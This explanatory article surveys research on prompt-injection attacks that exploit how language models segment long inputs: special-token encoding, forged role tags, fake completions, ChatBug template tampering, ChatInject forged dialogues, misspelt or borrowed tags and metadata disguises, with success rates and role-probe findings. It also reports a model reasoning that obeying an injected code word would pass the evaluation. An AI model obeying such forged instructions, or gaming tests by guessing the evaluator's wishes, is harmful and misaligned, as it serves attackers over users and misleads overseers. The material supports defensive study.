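# Positional and Boundary Attacks on How Language Models Segment Long Inputs

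## What does a language model receive when it reads a long input?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Assistants built on such models read the developer's directions, the user's request, and outside text such as web pages, emails or files. The model receives all of this as a single sequence and must infer which part came from whom. Attackers exploit that step in two ways. A positional attack depends on where in a long input the attacker places an instruction. In a boundary attack, the attacker writes the outside text to resemble the end of a document or the start of a message from someone with more authority. If either works, the assistant does what the attacker wanted instead of what the user asked for.

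### From a web page to a list of numbers

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant's developer has already written a short set of directions, which the user never sees. The model then calls a tool, a piece of outside software that fetches the page and returns its text. A model that acts through tools is called an agent.

A language model receives its input as numbers, not text. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of values it learned in training) for each number and combines these vectors with information about the order of the tokens. It then uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

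A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. In current models this is often hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one web page fits easily. A large collection of program files may not fit, so coding agents read files in portions. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agent Opencode, which fetches 200 lines at a time by default. The model does not receive a sentence on line 900 unless the agent requests more lines.

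A chat template, a fixed format that comes with each model, joins the separate messages into one sequence. It labels every stretch of text with a role, meaning the source the text is supposed to have: system for the developer's directions, user for the request, assistant for the model's own output, reasoning for its private working, and tool for whatever a tool returns. The markers that open and close a role's text are role tags. For the web page, the result looks roughly like this, with invented lengths and one token per tag:

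| Stretch of the sequence | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tag that opens system text | Chat template | 1 |
| Directions to the assistant | Developer | 60 |
| Tag that closes system text, tag that opens user text | Chat template | 2 |
| Request for a summary, with the page's address | User | 25 |
| Tag that closes user text, tag that opens assistant text | Chat template | 2 |
| Call to the tool that fetches pages | Model | 30 |
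| Tag that closes assistant text, tag that opens tool output | Chat template | 2 |
| The page: headings, article, readers' comments, footer | The site and its visitors | 6,000 |
| Tag that closes tool output, tag that opens assistant text | Chat template | 2 |

Of these 6,124 tokens, strangers wrote about 98%. Nine tokens carry the information about who wrote what.

Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". If the software leaves off the last tag in the table, which opens the assistant's text, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The tags steer the model because it saw them in training at the points where one kind of text changed to another. The choice of tags is a convention. For example, two chat models trained from the same base model use different tags, and either would do much worse with the other's.

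Roles began as a way of formatting prompts. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for general readers, recalls that people who used GPT-3 in 2020 typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts, because the model had seen written dialogue in training and would continue it. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began adding the labels. The tool role came later, for the results of simple function calls, and agents now receive nearly everything from outside through it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes roles as encoding privilege. System text outranks the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. Developers train models to respect this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, but it can help only if the model identifies the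 roles correctly.

### The same characters in two encodings

A role tag can reach the model as ordinary tokens or as a dedicated vocabulary entry, and a person reading the text cannot tell which. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the company's first chat format used ordinary strings as role tags, and the tokenizer split each into about three ordinary tokens. It split the same string the same way when a user typed it into a message, so nothing in the tag itself distinguished the template's version from the user's. From its second tokenizer on, Mistral AI added vocabulary entries that exist only as numbers, which no typed string should be able to produce.

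These reserved entries are special tokens. Simon Willison (2024) gives the numbers for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. The tag that opens the assistant's text is token 32001. The same characters, encoded as plain text, become six ordinary tokens: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. (Token 29989 is the vertical bar, which appears twice in the tag.) If the template always uses the reserved number, and the software always encodes those characters as ordinary tokens when they arrive from outside, then every special token in the sequence marks a true boundary.

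Many tokenizers convert any string that matches a special token into that token's reserved number, wherever the string came from. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that only the defender controls this conversion, because the attacker supplies characters and the server's tokenizer turns them into numbers. The request and the audit log show the same string whether it becomes the reserved number or ordinary text, so an operator who inspects them will not notice the difference. They report that vLLM, a common program for running open models, passes such a string inside a tool result to the model as the reserved token.

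Since August 2023, Hugging Face's tokenizers have had an option that encodes the markers as ordinary text instead. It applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Many configurations do not declare the markers around tool calls and tool output, which are the most dangerous ones to leave unprotected in an agent that reads web pages. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option does not affect these tool markers.

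### Segmenting without a parser

If the software gets the encoding right and all nine tags in the table are genuine, there is a perfectly reliable way to find the role of any token. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a common format in which the role's name follows the opening special token. The method is to go back to the most recent special token and read the name right after it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, would need only two layers to do this.

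A language model has no parser, the routine that ordinary software uses to find the boundaries in a structured file before handing each part to the code that deals with it. The model applies the same computation to the developer's directions, the role tags and any web page in the input, and any token can affect what comes next. Simon Willison (2023) made this point about delimiters, the strings that developers place around a passage to show where it begins and ends. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, he wrote that the difference between instructions and input "is flattened down to that sequence of integers".

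Any ability a model has to keep the parts of its input separate comes from training examples. Edelman and colleagues argue that these examples can teach several different skills. In training conversations, text under a user tag also reads like a request, and tool output also looks like data. A model can therefore label nearly all of this text correctly by relying on the tags, on style, or on anything that resembles a tag. These methods give different results only when someone writes a passage in which the signals conflict, as attackers do. Ye and colleagues call role boundaries inside a model "soft inferences". A model's segmentation of its input is thus a learned guess that is usually correct.

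### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers know a similar problem as SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. If the text contains the character that ends a quoted value, the database treats the data as finished and executes what follows as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with empty slots, and the database parses it and fixes its structure before putting the visitor's text into the slots. The database never parses that text as SQL, so nothing the visitor writes can become a command.

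Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher whose remarks prompted Willison's post on special tokens, compared the encoding fault to SQL injection. The comparison holds up well for this fault because in both cases the system treats a string from outside as structure, and correct encoding prevents it.

The comparison with SQL injection is misleading for prompt injection as a whole. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers who think in terms of SQL will expect a complete fix that may never come. A database is designed to treat commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Special tokens somewhat resemble the slots in a parameterised query, but a slot is safe because the database never has to interpret its contents. A model has to interpret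 a page to summarise it. If the page is a recipe, or a forum thread in which people tell each other what to do, the model must understand the commands and report them without carrying any out.

David C concludes that developers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider may talk into misusing its powers, and should limit those powers. This is sound advice for anyone building an assistant today. The stronger suggestion, that a complete fix may never exist, is harder to judge. The rule that Edelman and colleagues describe shows that correctly encoded input contains the boundaries in an easily extracted form, but nothing compels the model to follow them.

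### Indirect prompt injection

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first known report of the attack to 3 May 2022, when the company Preamble privately told OpenAI about what it called command injection. Ten days later, a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to a "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) later acknowledged that this use of the term predated his own. The name caught on that September, after Riley Goodside, a data scientist, asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task, and the model followed that instruction. Willison wrote up the example the next day and named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Within the week, he published a second post, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), in which he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection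 but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

In Goodside's example, the user typed the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to be the user. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when the user could not see them. They named this indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in untrusted text that the model reads while doing someone else's task. Text is untrusted when its source has no authority to instruct the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works for the user, and an external source that the agent consults, which is the only one the attacker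 needs to control.

In the summary example, the attacker might be a visitor who left a comment under the article weeks ago, telling any assistant that reads it to recommend a particular shop. This injected instruction takes up a few dozen of the 6,000 tokens that the tool returns. The user, the developer and perhaps the site's owner don't know it is there.

### Counting successes

Researchers mainly report two figures for such attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the model or agent completes. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without utility, because an assistant that refuses to open any web page has an attack success rate of zero but cannot summarise one.

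Definitions of a successful attack vary. Zhan and colleagues used two common benchmarks. InjecAgent counts an attack as successful if the model's next output contains a call to the attacker's tool, while AgentDojo runs the task to its end and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal, because a model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks. To account for this, Edelman and colleagues also measured how often each model carried out the same task when the real user asked, and judged the attack against that figure.

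For long inputs the most useful step is to split the attack success rate in two:

attack success rate = chance that the model reads the injected instruction × chance that it obeys, once it has read it

In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries the comment about the shop in two places, with 200 runs for each. When the comment is on the page the user wants summarised, the agent reads it in 160 runs and obeys it in 40 of those, so the attack succeeds in 80% × 25% = 20% of runs. When the comment is on a page linked from that one, the agent reads it in only 50 runs but again obeys it in 40, so the attack succeeds in 25% × 80% = 20% of runs. The success rates are the same, but the attacks call for different remedies. A rule that keeps the agent from following links would stop the second attack but not the first.

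The second factor is the conditional success rate, which is the share of runs in which the model obeyed the injected instruction, counting only runs in which it read the instruction. Day and colleagues measured both factors with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after planting an instruction at the start of the README, the introductory file of a software project. In the projects with the least modular code, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed in 47.6% of those, for an overall rate of about 44%. In the most modular projects, it opened the file in 86.0% of sessions and obeyed in 30.6% of those, or about 26% overall. Most of the drop occurred because the agent obeyed less often after opening the file, which it did nearly as often in both groups.

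The split also shows when a conditional success rate is based on too few runs to be reliable. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for eight models that work as agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77 to 88% for code and data files. Its conditional success rate on the README and to-do files was high but came from only a handful of runs. Even if the model followed the attacker's instructions every time it opened those files, an attack that relied on them would succeed in fewer than 5% of runs.

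Studies use different tests for whether an agent has read a file. Day and colleagues count a session once the agent opens the file. Guo and colleagues check that the injected text appears word for word in what the agent retrieved. This second test is more reliable, because an agent that fetches a long file in parts can open it without ever receiving the injected text. Neither test measures how much the model used the text.

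A failed attack also does not mean that the model detected it. Guo and colleagues classified the injected instructions that reached a model but failed. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of them, explicitly refused 0.7%, and tried unsuccessfully to follow the remaining 18.0%. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 33.2% and ignored the other 66.8%.

### Place and appearance

The attacker in this setting cannot change the developer's directions, the user's request or the model. The attacker can choose only where to put the injected instruction and what to make it look like.

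An instruction's placement affects both factors in the product. Guo and colleagues divide placement into the surface that carries the instruction, such as a web page, code file or calendar entry, and the instruction's position at the start, middle or end of that surface. The surface largely determines whether the agent reads the instruction at all. The position helps determine where the instruction falls in the input sequence, and models use text in some parts of the sequence more than in others.

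Appearance mainly affects the second factor. The visitor might state the demand in a plain sentence, or might write a comment that imitates the end of the page and the start of a new request, including forged role tags, hoping the model will mistake the words for the user's own.

An attacker does best to choose an instruction's position together with whether to wrap it in forged role tags. When Day and colleagues moved an instruction within README files, the model obeyed the plain version most often at the beginning of the file and the wrapped version most often at the end.

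## What happens when untrusted text imitates a boundary?

An attacker cannot move the real boundaries in a model's input, but can write forged markers, which are text that imitates a delimiter, a role tag or another sign of document structure. Forged markers misrepresent the input in different ways, and each way gives the model a reason to discount something different.

| What the text pretends | What it looks like | What the model may discount |
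|---|---|---|
| The document has ended | A copy of the closing delimiter, then an instruction | The rule that enclosed text is only data |
| The task is complete | An invented answer to the user's request, then a new request | The user's request, as already dealt with |
| A new speaker has begun | Role tags that close the tool output and open system or user text | The low authority of tool output |
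| A conversation has taken place | Invented turns in which a user asks and an assistant agrees | The strangeness of the demand, which the assistant seems to have accepted |
| The text is metadata | An erratum, an author's note, a list of questions and answers, a block of settings | The document's original content |

One attack can combine several of these.

### A false ending and a false answer

In May 2023, a course co-presented by OpenAI recommended delimiters as protection against prompt injection, using the example of a prompt that asks the model to summarise a delimited passage. Willison replied that the obvious attack is to type the closing delimiter inside the passage, so that whatever follows looks like the developer's own text. He thought this was easy to prevent, because the software can strip the delimiter from incoming text or give each request a random delimiter that the attacker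 cannot guess.

His own attack contained no delimiters, so stripping or randomising them would have changed nothing. The passage praised owls in one sentence, summarised that sentence in one line, and then asked for a poem about a panda. OpenAI's model wrote the poem. In a chat, an answer usually comes before the next request, so a model that treats the false summary as the answer would naturally continue by responding to the request for a poem.

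Researchers now call this trick fake completion. Willison showed that it could work on one model, but did not measure how often. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) combined fake completion with a demand to ignore earlier instructions. Across 13 sets of tasks, the combined attack succeeded 72% of the time against an undefended Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 56% for the injected instruction alone. The difference was proportionally largest in some of the longest inputs. On three sets of long documents where the user wanted one answer or one passage, the success rate rose from 14% to 33%, from 10% to 28% and from 17% to 59%. Because the attack also included the demand, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the false answer.

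### ChatBug: a user tampers with the template

Forged role tags first drew attention as a way for users to get past a model's refusals. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that training teaches a model to expect its chat template, but users don't have to follow it. They sent 520 harmful instructions to eight models, including Llama-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and altered the template in two ways. A format mismatch removes the role tags or replaces them with another model's. A message overflow extends the user's message past the tag that opens the assistant's text, so the sequence already contains the first words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues.

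Llama-3 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, as judged by a second model. The rate rose to 50.0% with the role tags removed and 84.2% when the overflow supplied a stock three-word opening for its answer. Openings written for each request raised it to 94.1%. Claude 3 Opus went from zero to 24.2% with the stock opening and 48.1% with the tailored ones. However, when the researchers replaced Llama-3's tags with OpenAI's published format, its rate was only 0.2%. Llama-3's refusals seem to have depended on some recognisable chat format, but not on its own exact tags.

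The attacker in ChatBug has more control than someone who plants text in a web page. Planted text can add role tags but cannot delete the genuine ones, so only part of ChatBug applies to indirect prompt injection.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Vicuna, the model on which the attacks had the highest average success rate, on examples of both attacks. After 20 passes through the data, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time. Vicuna's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which they call significant degradation. The drop seems modest, especially as two other defences lowered the score about as much and stopped far fewer attacks. The choice of test examples is a better reason for caution. They came from the same two attacks as the training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how Vicuna would handle a new kind of forgery.

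### ChatInject: forged turns inside tool output

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, brought the forged template to indirect prompt injection, in work that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's directions. They compared four payloads, which combine two kinds of content with two kinds of formatting:

- **Plain instruction:** a loud order to disregard everything earlier, followed by the attacker's task.
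- **Tagged instruction:** the same words, with the order inside forged system tags and the task inside forged user tags.
- **Plain dialogue:** an invented conversation of seven turns, with the speakers' roles written as ordinary words.
- **Tagged dialogue:** an invented conversation in which the target model's own role tags mark every turn.

GPT-4.1 generated the dialogues. Each opens with a system message that presents the attacker's task as an extra request from the user. The turns then make the task seem necessary and divide it into harmless-looking steps, and the assistant agrees to carry it out. In one example, the supposed user asks what a transaction requires, the assistant says it must check the user's phone model, and the user then asks it to send the transaction with that detail included. The attacker has only one chance to inject text, but the dialogue lets them simulate the gradual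 persuasion that works in real conversations.

The study covered nine models. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for the six with public templates, first for the plain payload and then for the tagged one. The averages for the dialogues on AgentDojo, and for the plain dialogues on InjecAgent, are calculated from the figures for each model.

| Model | InjecAgent, instruction | InjecAgent, dialogue | AgentDojo, instruction | AgentDojo, dialogue |
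|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 → 39.4 | 10.7 → 65.9 | 17.5 → 54.8 | 60.9 → 80.5 |
| GPT-oss | 0.0 → 14.2 | 0.1 → 16.9 | 0.3 → 51.4 | 3.6 → 55.5 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 → 79.4 | 16.6 → 88.3 | 1.0 → 17.2 | 1.8 → 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 0.1 → 71.5 | 0.3 → 20.3 | 17.5 → 48.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 → 67.4 | 17.2 → 61.0 | 5.9 → 29.3 | 12.3 → 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 → 17.7 | 1.6 → 10.4 | 6.1 → 19.3 | 23.7 → 24.7 |
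| Average | 15.13 → 45.90 | 7.72 → 52.33 | 5.18 → 32.05 | 19.97 → 38.97 |

Tags raised the success rate for every model, payload and benchmark, though sometimes by very little. The dialogue helped less consistently. Without tags, it succeeded less often than a plain instruction on InjecAgent, mostly because of Llama-4, but much more often on AgentDojo. There, Qwen-3 obeyed the untagged dialogue in 60.9% of cases and the tagged instruction in only 54.8%, so for this model a persuasive story worked as well as forged role tags. Kimi-K2 obeyed the tagged instruction more often than the tagged dialogue on both benchmarks. Making the dialogue longer did not raise the success rate.

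The researchers also forged the template's reasoning and tool-call sections. When they added a fake tool call to the tagged instruction, the rate on AgentDojo rose from 54.8% to 69.4% for Qwen-3 and from 29.3% to 44.2% for Kimi-K2, but fell slightly for GPT-oss, from 51.4% to 47.4%.

On InjecAgent, tagging the injected instruction raised the attack success rate least against Grok-2, by about one point. Grok-2's template separates turns with a light marker and names the roles in ordinary words, such as "System:". The rate rose much more against Qwen-3 and GLM-4.5, which have explicit role tags. Chang and colleagues suggest that a forged version of Grok-2's template carries little more authority than plain text. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because the same tags tripled the success rate against Grok-2 on AgentDojo.

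The two benchmarks also rank the models differently. Llama-4 looks the most vulnerable of the six to a tagged instruction on InjecAgent and the least vulnerable on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's stricter definition of success may be the reason. Llama-4 completed 22.8% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks with no attack present, and an agent that fails most of its users' tasks will probably fail many of the attacker's too.

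Attack success rates understate the harm to users, because an attack can ruin the user's task without achieving anything for the attacker. Averaged over the six models, utility on AgentDojo was about 63% with no attack, 46% with a plain instruction in the tool output and 33% with a tagged one. Kimi-K2 fell from 71.5% under the plain instruction to 35.0% under the tagged one. For GPT-oss, the plain instruction succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, yet utility dropped from 66.7% to 19.6% because the agent made extra tool calls that ended the run early.

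### What the model responds to in a forged role tag

Forged boundaries can shift a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Chang and colleagues measured how attention from the last token of the input divided between the user's instruction and the attacker's. With forged tags, the attacker's share rose from 47% to 54% in Qwen-3 and from 49% to 68% in GPT-oss. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports a similar shift from the original content towards a forged assistant reply and user query. These measurements are consistent with the model mistaking the forged turn for a real one, but they do not show that the shift in attention caused the model to obey the attacker.

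In a more informative experiment, Zhan and colleagues kept the text of each forged role tag fixed and changed only its encoding, from the reserved number to ordinary tokens. Splitting a tag into ordinary tokens makes the input longer, so they also split ordinary words in the comparison version to equalise the token counts.

Encoding forged role tags as ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones cut the attack's success rate on InjecAgent's harmful-action cases from 97.8% to 39.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 71.1% to 11.1% for GLM-4.5 and from 84.8% to 26.2% for Seed-OSS-36B. With the benchmark's data-theft cases included, the drops for these three models ranged from 39 to 66 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, forged tags in ordinary tokens worked less well than the same injection with roles in plain words, which succeeded 51.6% of the time. Zhan and colleagues attribute the lower success rates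 with ordinary tokens to training, where reserved tokens occur only at genuine boundaries, so the model learns to treat them as the start of a new turn.

For Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the attack's success rate fell only from 83.4% to 75.3%. Spelling had the largest effect, with capitalising the first letter of each split tag lowering the rate by another 39 points. The model normally writes out some reasoning before it acts, and when the researchers suppressed this, the gap between the two encodings widened from 8 to 50 points. Qwen3-8B apparently used its reasoning to infer from the text alone that a new turn had begun.

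The exception matters because an earlier experiment used the same model. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* found that splitting the role tags barely changed the probability of the attacker's tool call, from 100.00% to 99.99%, and concluded that tag-like text was what mattered. Zhan and colleagues point out that the probability in those cases was too close to 100% to show a difference. They reproduced the tiny shift with the same measure, but when they split the tags the same way and counted completed attacks instead, they found a gap of 54 points.

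A model can therefore mistake a forged turn for a real one because of the reserved token, the text, or both. Correct encoding removes only the reserved token. Text can mislead a model even without tag-like strings. Ye and colleagues used probes that read a role from a model's internal state and found that text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning even inside user tags.

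### Borrowed and misspelt tags

An attacker often does not know which model an agent runs on, or the model's template may be secret. Chang and colleagues tested whether one model's role tags work on another. To compare two templates, they joined each template's tags into a string, passed both strings through a small model from the target's family, and averaged the internal vectors for each string. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when the averages point the same way.

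The attack succeeded more often when the borrowed template was more similar to the model's own. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 followed instructions 54.8% of the time in its own tags, 47.0% in Kimi-K2's, 19.2% in Grok-2's, and 17.5% in plain text. A poorly matched template can also work less often than plain text. On InjecAgent, Llama-4 followed the plain instruction in 50.1% of cases, but in only 14.0% to 40.5% when it was in another model's tags.

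Borrowed tags also worked on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are not public. With Qwen-3's tags, the average success rate against these three rose from 4.4% to 29.6% on InjecAgent and from 7.6% to 23.5% on AgentDojo. Chang and colleagues infer that closed models use templates much like those of the same companies' open models, but only some of the results fit. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to GPT-oss's tags on AgentDojo, as expected, but to Qwen-3's on InjecAgent. Grok-3 followed instructions in the tags of Gemma-3, a Google model, in 50.9% of InjecAgent cases, but those in Grok-2's tags in only 19.7%. The cause could just as easily be how the companies' servers encode such strings, which outsiders cannot see. An attacker doesn't need to know the cause, because wrapping the instruction in several models' tags at once worked better than the plain version on all three models,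 and gave steadier results than picking a single template at random.

Deleting every known role tag from tool output would turn a tagged instruction back into a plain one, but an attacker can evade a filter that looks for exact matches by altering the tags slightly. The researchers tested this by randomly removing, replacing or inserting 10% of the characters in the tags. On Qwen-3, GPT-oss and Llama-4, all the altered versions still succeeded more often than the corresponding plain attack. When the payload used a single template, inserting characters generally reduced the success rate less than removing or replacing them.

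Replacing the letters in the tags with look-alikes from other alphabets removed the advantage. Success on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% for GPT-oss, exactly the rates for plain text. For Llama-4, it fell from 17.2% to 1.5%. The model works from tokens, and the look-alike letters produce very different ones, even though a person would find the look-alike tag more convincing than the misspelt one.

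A filter based on exact strings protects against too little, and a list of strings that look suspicious to people would be a poor substitute. Zhan and colleagues encoded the genuine tags as ordinary text, then tried between 115 and 133 replacement spellings on each model. With the best replacement, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% with no defence. On three of the four models, the best choice replaced each tag with an ordinary token whose learned vector was close to the reserved token's.

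### Text that poses as metadata

Documents contain many boundaries that have nothing to do with chat. Readers expect errata, footnotes, publishers' notes and leftover program settings, and they treat such text as part of the document's own commentary. An attack in *PIArena* exploits this expectation by having a model rewrite the injected instruction in ten ways. Nine imitate additions such as a privacy notice, a recent update, an editor's correction, a configuration block, a list of frequently asked questions, an author's note or a translator's note. One rewrite scatters the instruction across several short annotations, none of which looks like a command by itself.

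In the fake editor's correction, the attacker claims that the original text was wrong on exactly the point the user asked about, and presents their own wording as the verified replacement. A model that accepts the correction discounts the rest of the document and still appears to be answering the user's question. It can be misled this way without mistaking the note for a message from the user or the developer. The tenth rewrite uses no marker and continues the document in the same style.

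This attack succeeded 99% of the time on average against the undefended Qwen3-4B, compared with 72% for the combined attack and 56% for the bare instruction. Much of the difference may come from repeated attempts. The attack tries several versions of each disguise, revising the text based on the response after each failure and stopping at the first success, whereas the other two attacks use a fixed text. PAIR and TAP are a better comparison because they also revise their attempts but have no library of disguises. On one set of questions, they succeeded 87% and 85% of the time without a defence, compared with 100% for the disguised attack. Against PISanitizer, a defence that finds and removes injected text, each of them succeeded 5% of the time and the disguised attack 85%. The disguises thus seem to matter most for getting past a filter. Geng and colleagues don't give separate rates for the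 ten disguises, so the effectiveness of, for example, an editor's note and a configuration block may differ greatly.

### Claude Opus 5 and the same words in three places

Newer hosted models often follow undisguised injected instructions. Geng and colleagues planted mild demands, such as an advertisement or a false error message, in short passages. The bare instruction succeeded in 31% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learns from its past attempts. It succeeded in 40.0% of 30 AgentDojo cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53.3% against GPT-5.1. These rates do not isolate the effect of a forged role tag.

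A much smaller test does. In *Role Boundary Plasticity*, a forum post from 2026, Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company working on alignment, asked Claude Opus 5 about the weather in Boston and had a tool return the answer. An injected instruction told the model to ignore the question and reply with a nonsense code word. Fisher put the same text in different places, with six trials for each:

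| Where the instruction stood | Trials in which Opus 5 obeyed |
|---|---|
| In the tool result, as plain text | 0 of 6 |
| In a genuine user turn | 6 of 6 |
| In the tool result, behind generic forged markers | 33%, or 2 of 6 |
| In the tool result, behind a forged Llama 3 role tag | 83%, or 5 of 6 |

Obeying the instruction in the user turn is correct, because a user may ask for a code word. Opus 5 therefore distinguished the two roles perfectly in these trials when the tags were genuine. To test whether the wording of the forged versions made the difference, Fisher removed their markers and left the words unchanged, and the rate returned to zero. The most successful imitation copied the format of another company's model, which fits Chang and colleagues' findings on borrowed templates.

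Six trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, a result of 0 in 6 is compatible with a true rate as high as 46%, and 5 in 6 with anything from 36% to nearly 100%. The generic markers' two successes could easily be chance. The Llama 3 tag's five are harder to attribute to chance, although Fisher tried six formats and every trial used the same weather question.

Whether models obey also depends on what they are told to do. Fisher tested 16 larger models with calm instructions that contained no forged markers. The models obeyed in 85 of 96 trials when told to include the code word somewhere in the answer, but in only 33 of 96 when told to reply with only the code word. The Opus 5 test used the second, more conspicuous instruction. Its score of zero for plain text therefore does not mean that Opus 5 would ignore a quiet request to add a link to its answer, which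 is closer to what a real attacker wants.

Scores on tests of this kind can also partly reflect a model's guess about what the tester wants. In Fisher's full set of more than 5,000 attempts on 42 models, Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) identified the instruction as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials and obeyed it in 39 of those. In its written reasoning, it argued that producing the code word would pass the evaluation.

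## How does a model decide who is speaking?

When an agent obeys an instruction on a web page, the model may have mistaken the instruction for the user's, or it may have treated it as tool output and followed it anyway. Success rates don't distinguish these errors, so Ye and colleagues examined models' internal states. They concluded that the first error is the usual one. They call it role confusion, meaning that the model internally attributes text to a role other than its tagged one. According to them, text that resembles a trusted role's text also gains that role's authority.

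A model could resist an injected instruction in two ways. With role perception, it identifies the whole web page containing the instruction as tool output and follows no command in it, whatever the wording. With attack memorisation, it matches the command to attacks from its training, such as requests to upload a file of passwords. Both would score well on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but memorisation fails once an attacker finds a version of an attack that the training did not cover.

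### How a role probe works

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers build on. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from these numbers. It can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, so it works only if the model's activations already hold the property in a simple form. Ye and colleagues compute one such sum for each role and turn the sums into probabilities:

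probability of role r = exp(w_r · h + b_r) ÷ the total of the same expression over all roles

In this formula, h is the activation, and w_r and b_r are the weights and constant the probe learned for role r. The probabilities for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool add up to 100%. The paper calls them Systemness, Userness and so on. A passage's user score is the average Userness of its tokens.

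In ordinary conversations, tags and style nearly always agree, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognise the style, and its scores would then not measure the tags' effect. Ye and colleagues instead took about 1,250 passages of neutral web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each role's tags. The copies of a passage contained the same words, so a probe could tell them apart only by the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers left out the activations of the tags themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new passages and on real conversations, which its training had not included.

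### One conversation under three sets of tags

The main demonstration uses a short conversation in which someone asks gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. The conversation contains two questions, the model's private reasoning about each, and its answers. Ye and colleagues ran it through the model three times, changing only the tags.

| Tags in the input | Reasoning, scored as reasoning | Questions, scored as user text | Answers, scored as assistant text |
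|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| No tags | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

With the correct tags, the probe separated the roles well, scoring the questions only 3% as reasoning and the answers 5%. Removing the tags barely changed the scores, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags and should have had nothing left to detect. When user tags enclosed the whole conversation, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

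The last test, which put user tags around everything, is the most convincing. The probe has no option for text without a role, so untagged text has to score highly on some role. In the last test, "user" was the correct role for all the text, but the probe's reading still followed the writing style. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and writing style activate the same internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. A footnote makes the more cautious claim that the two overlap along the directions that a linear probe can read.

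### Four models and 200 conversations

One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues extended the test to 200 real conversations on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This time they took user-written text and replaced its user tags with tool tags. An instruction hidden in a web page also reaches an agent as user-style text inside tool tags.

| User-style text inside tool tags | User score | Tool score |
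|---|---|---|
| Expected if tags decided the role | About 0% | About 100% |
| Measured, range over the four models | 76–88% | 9–20% |

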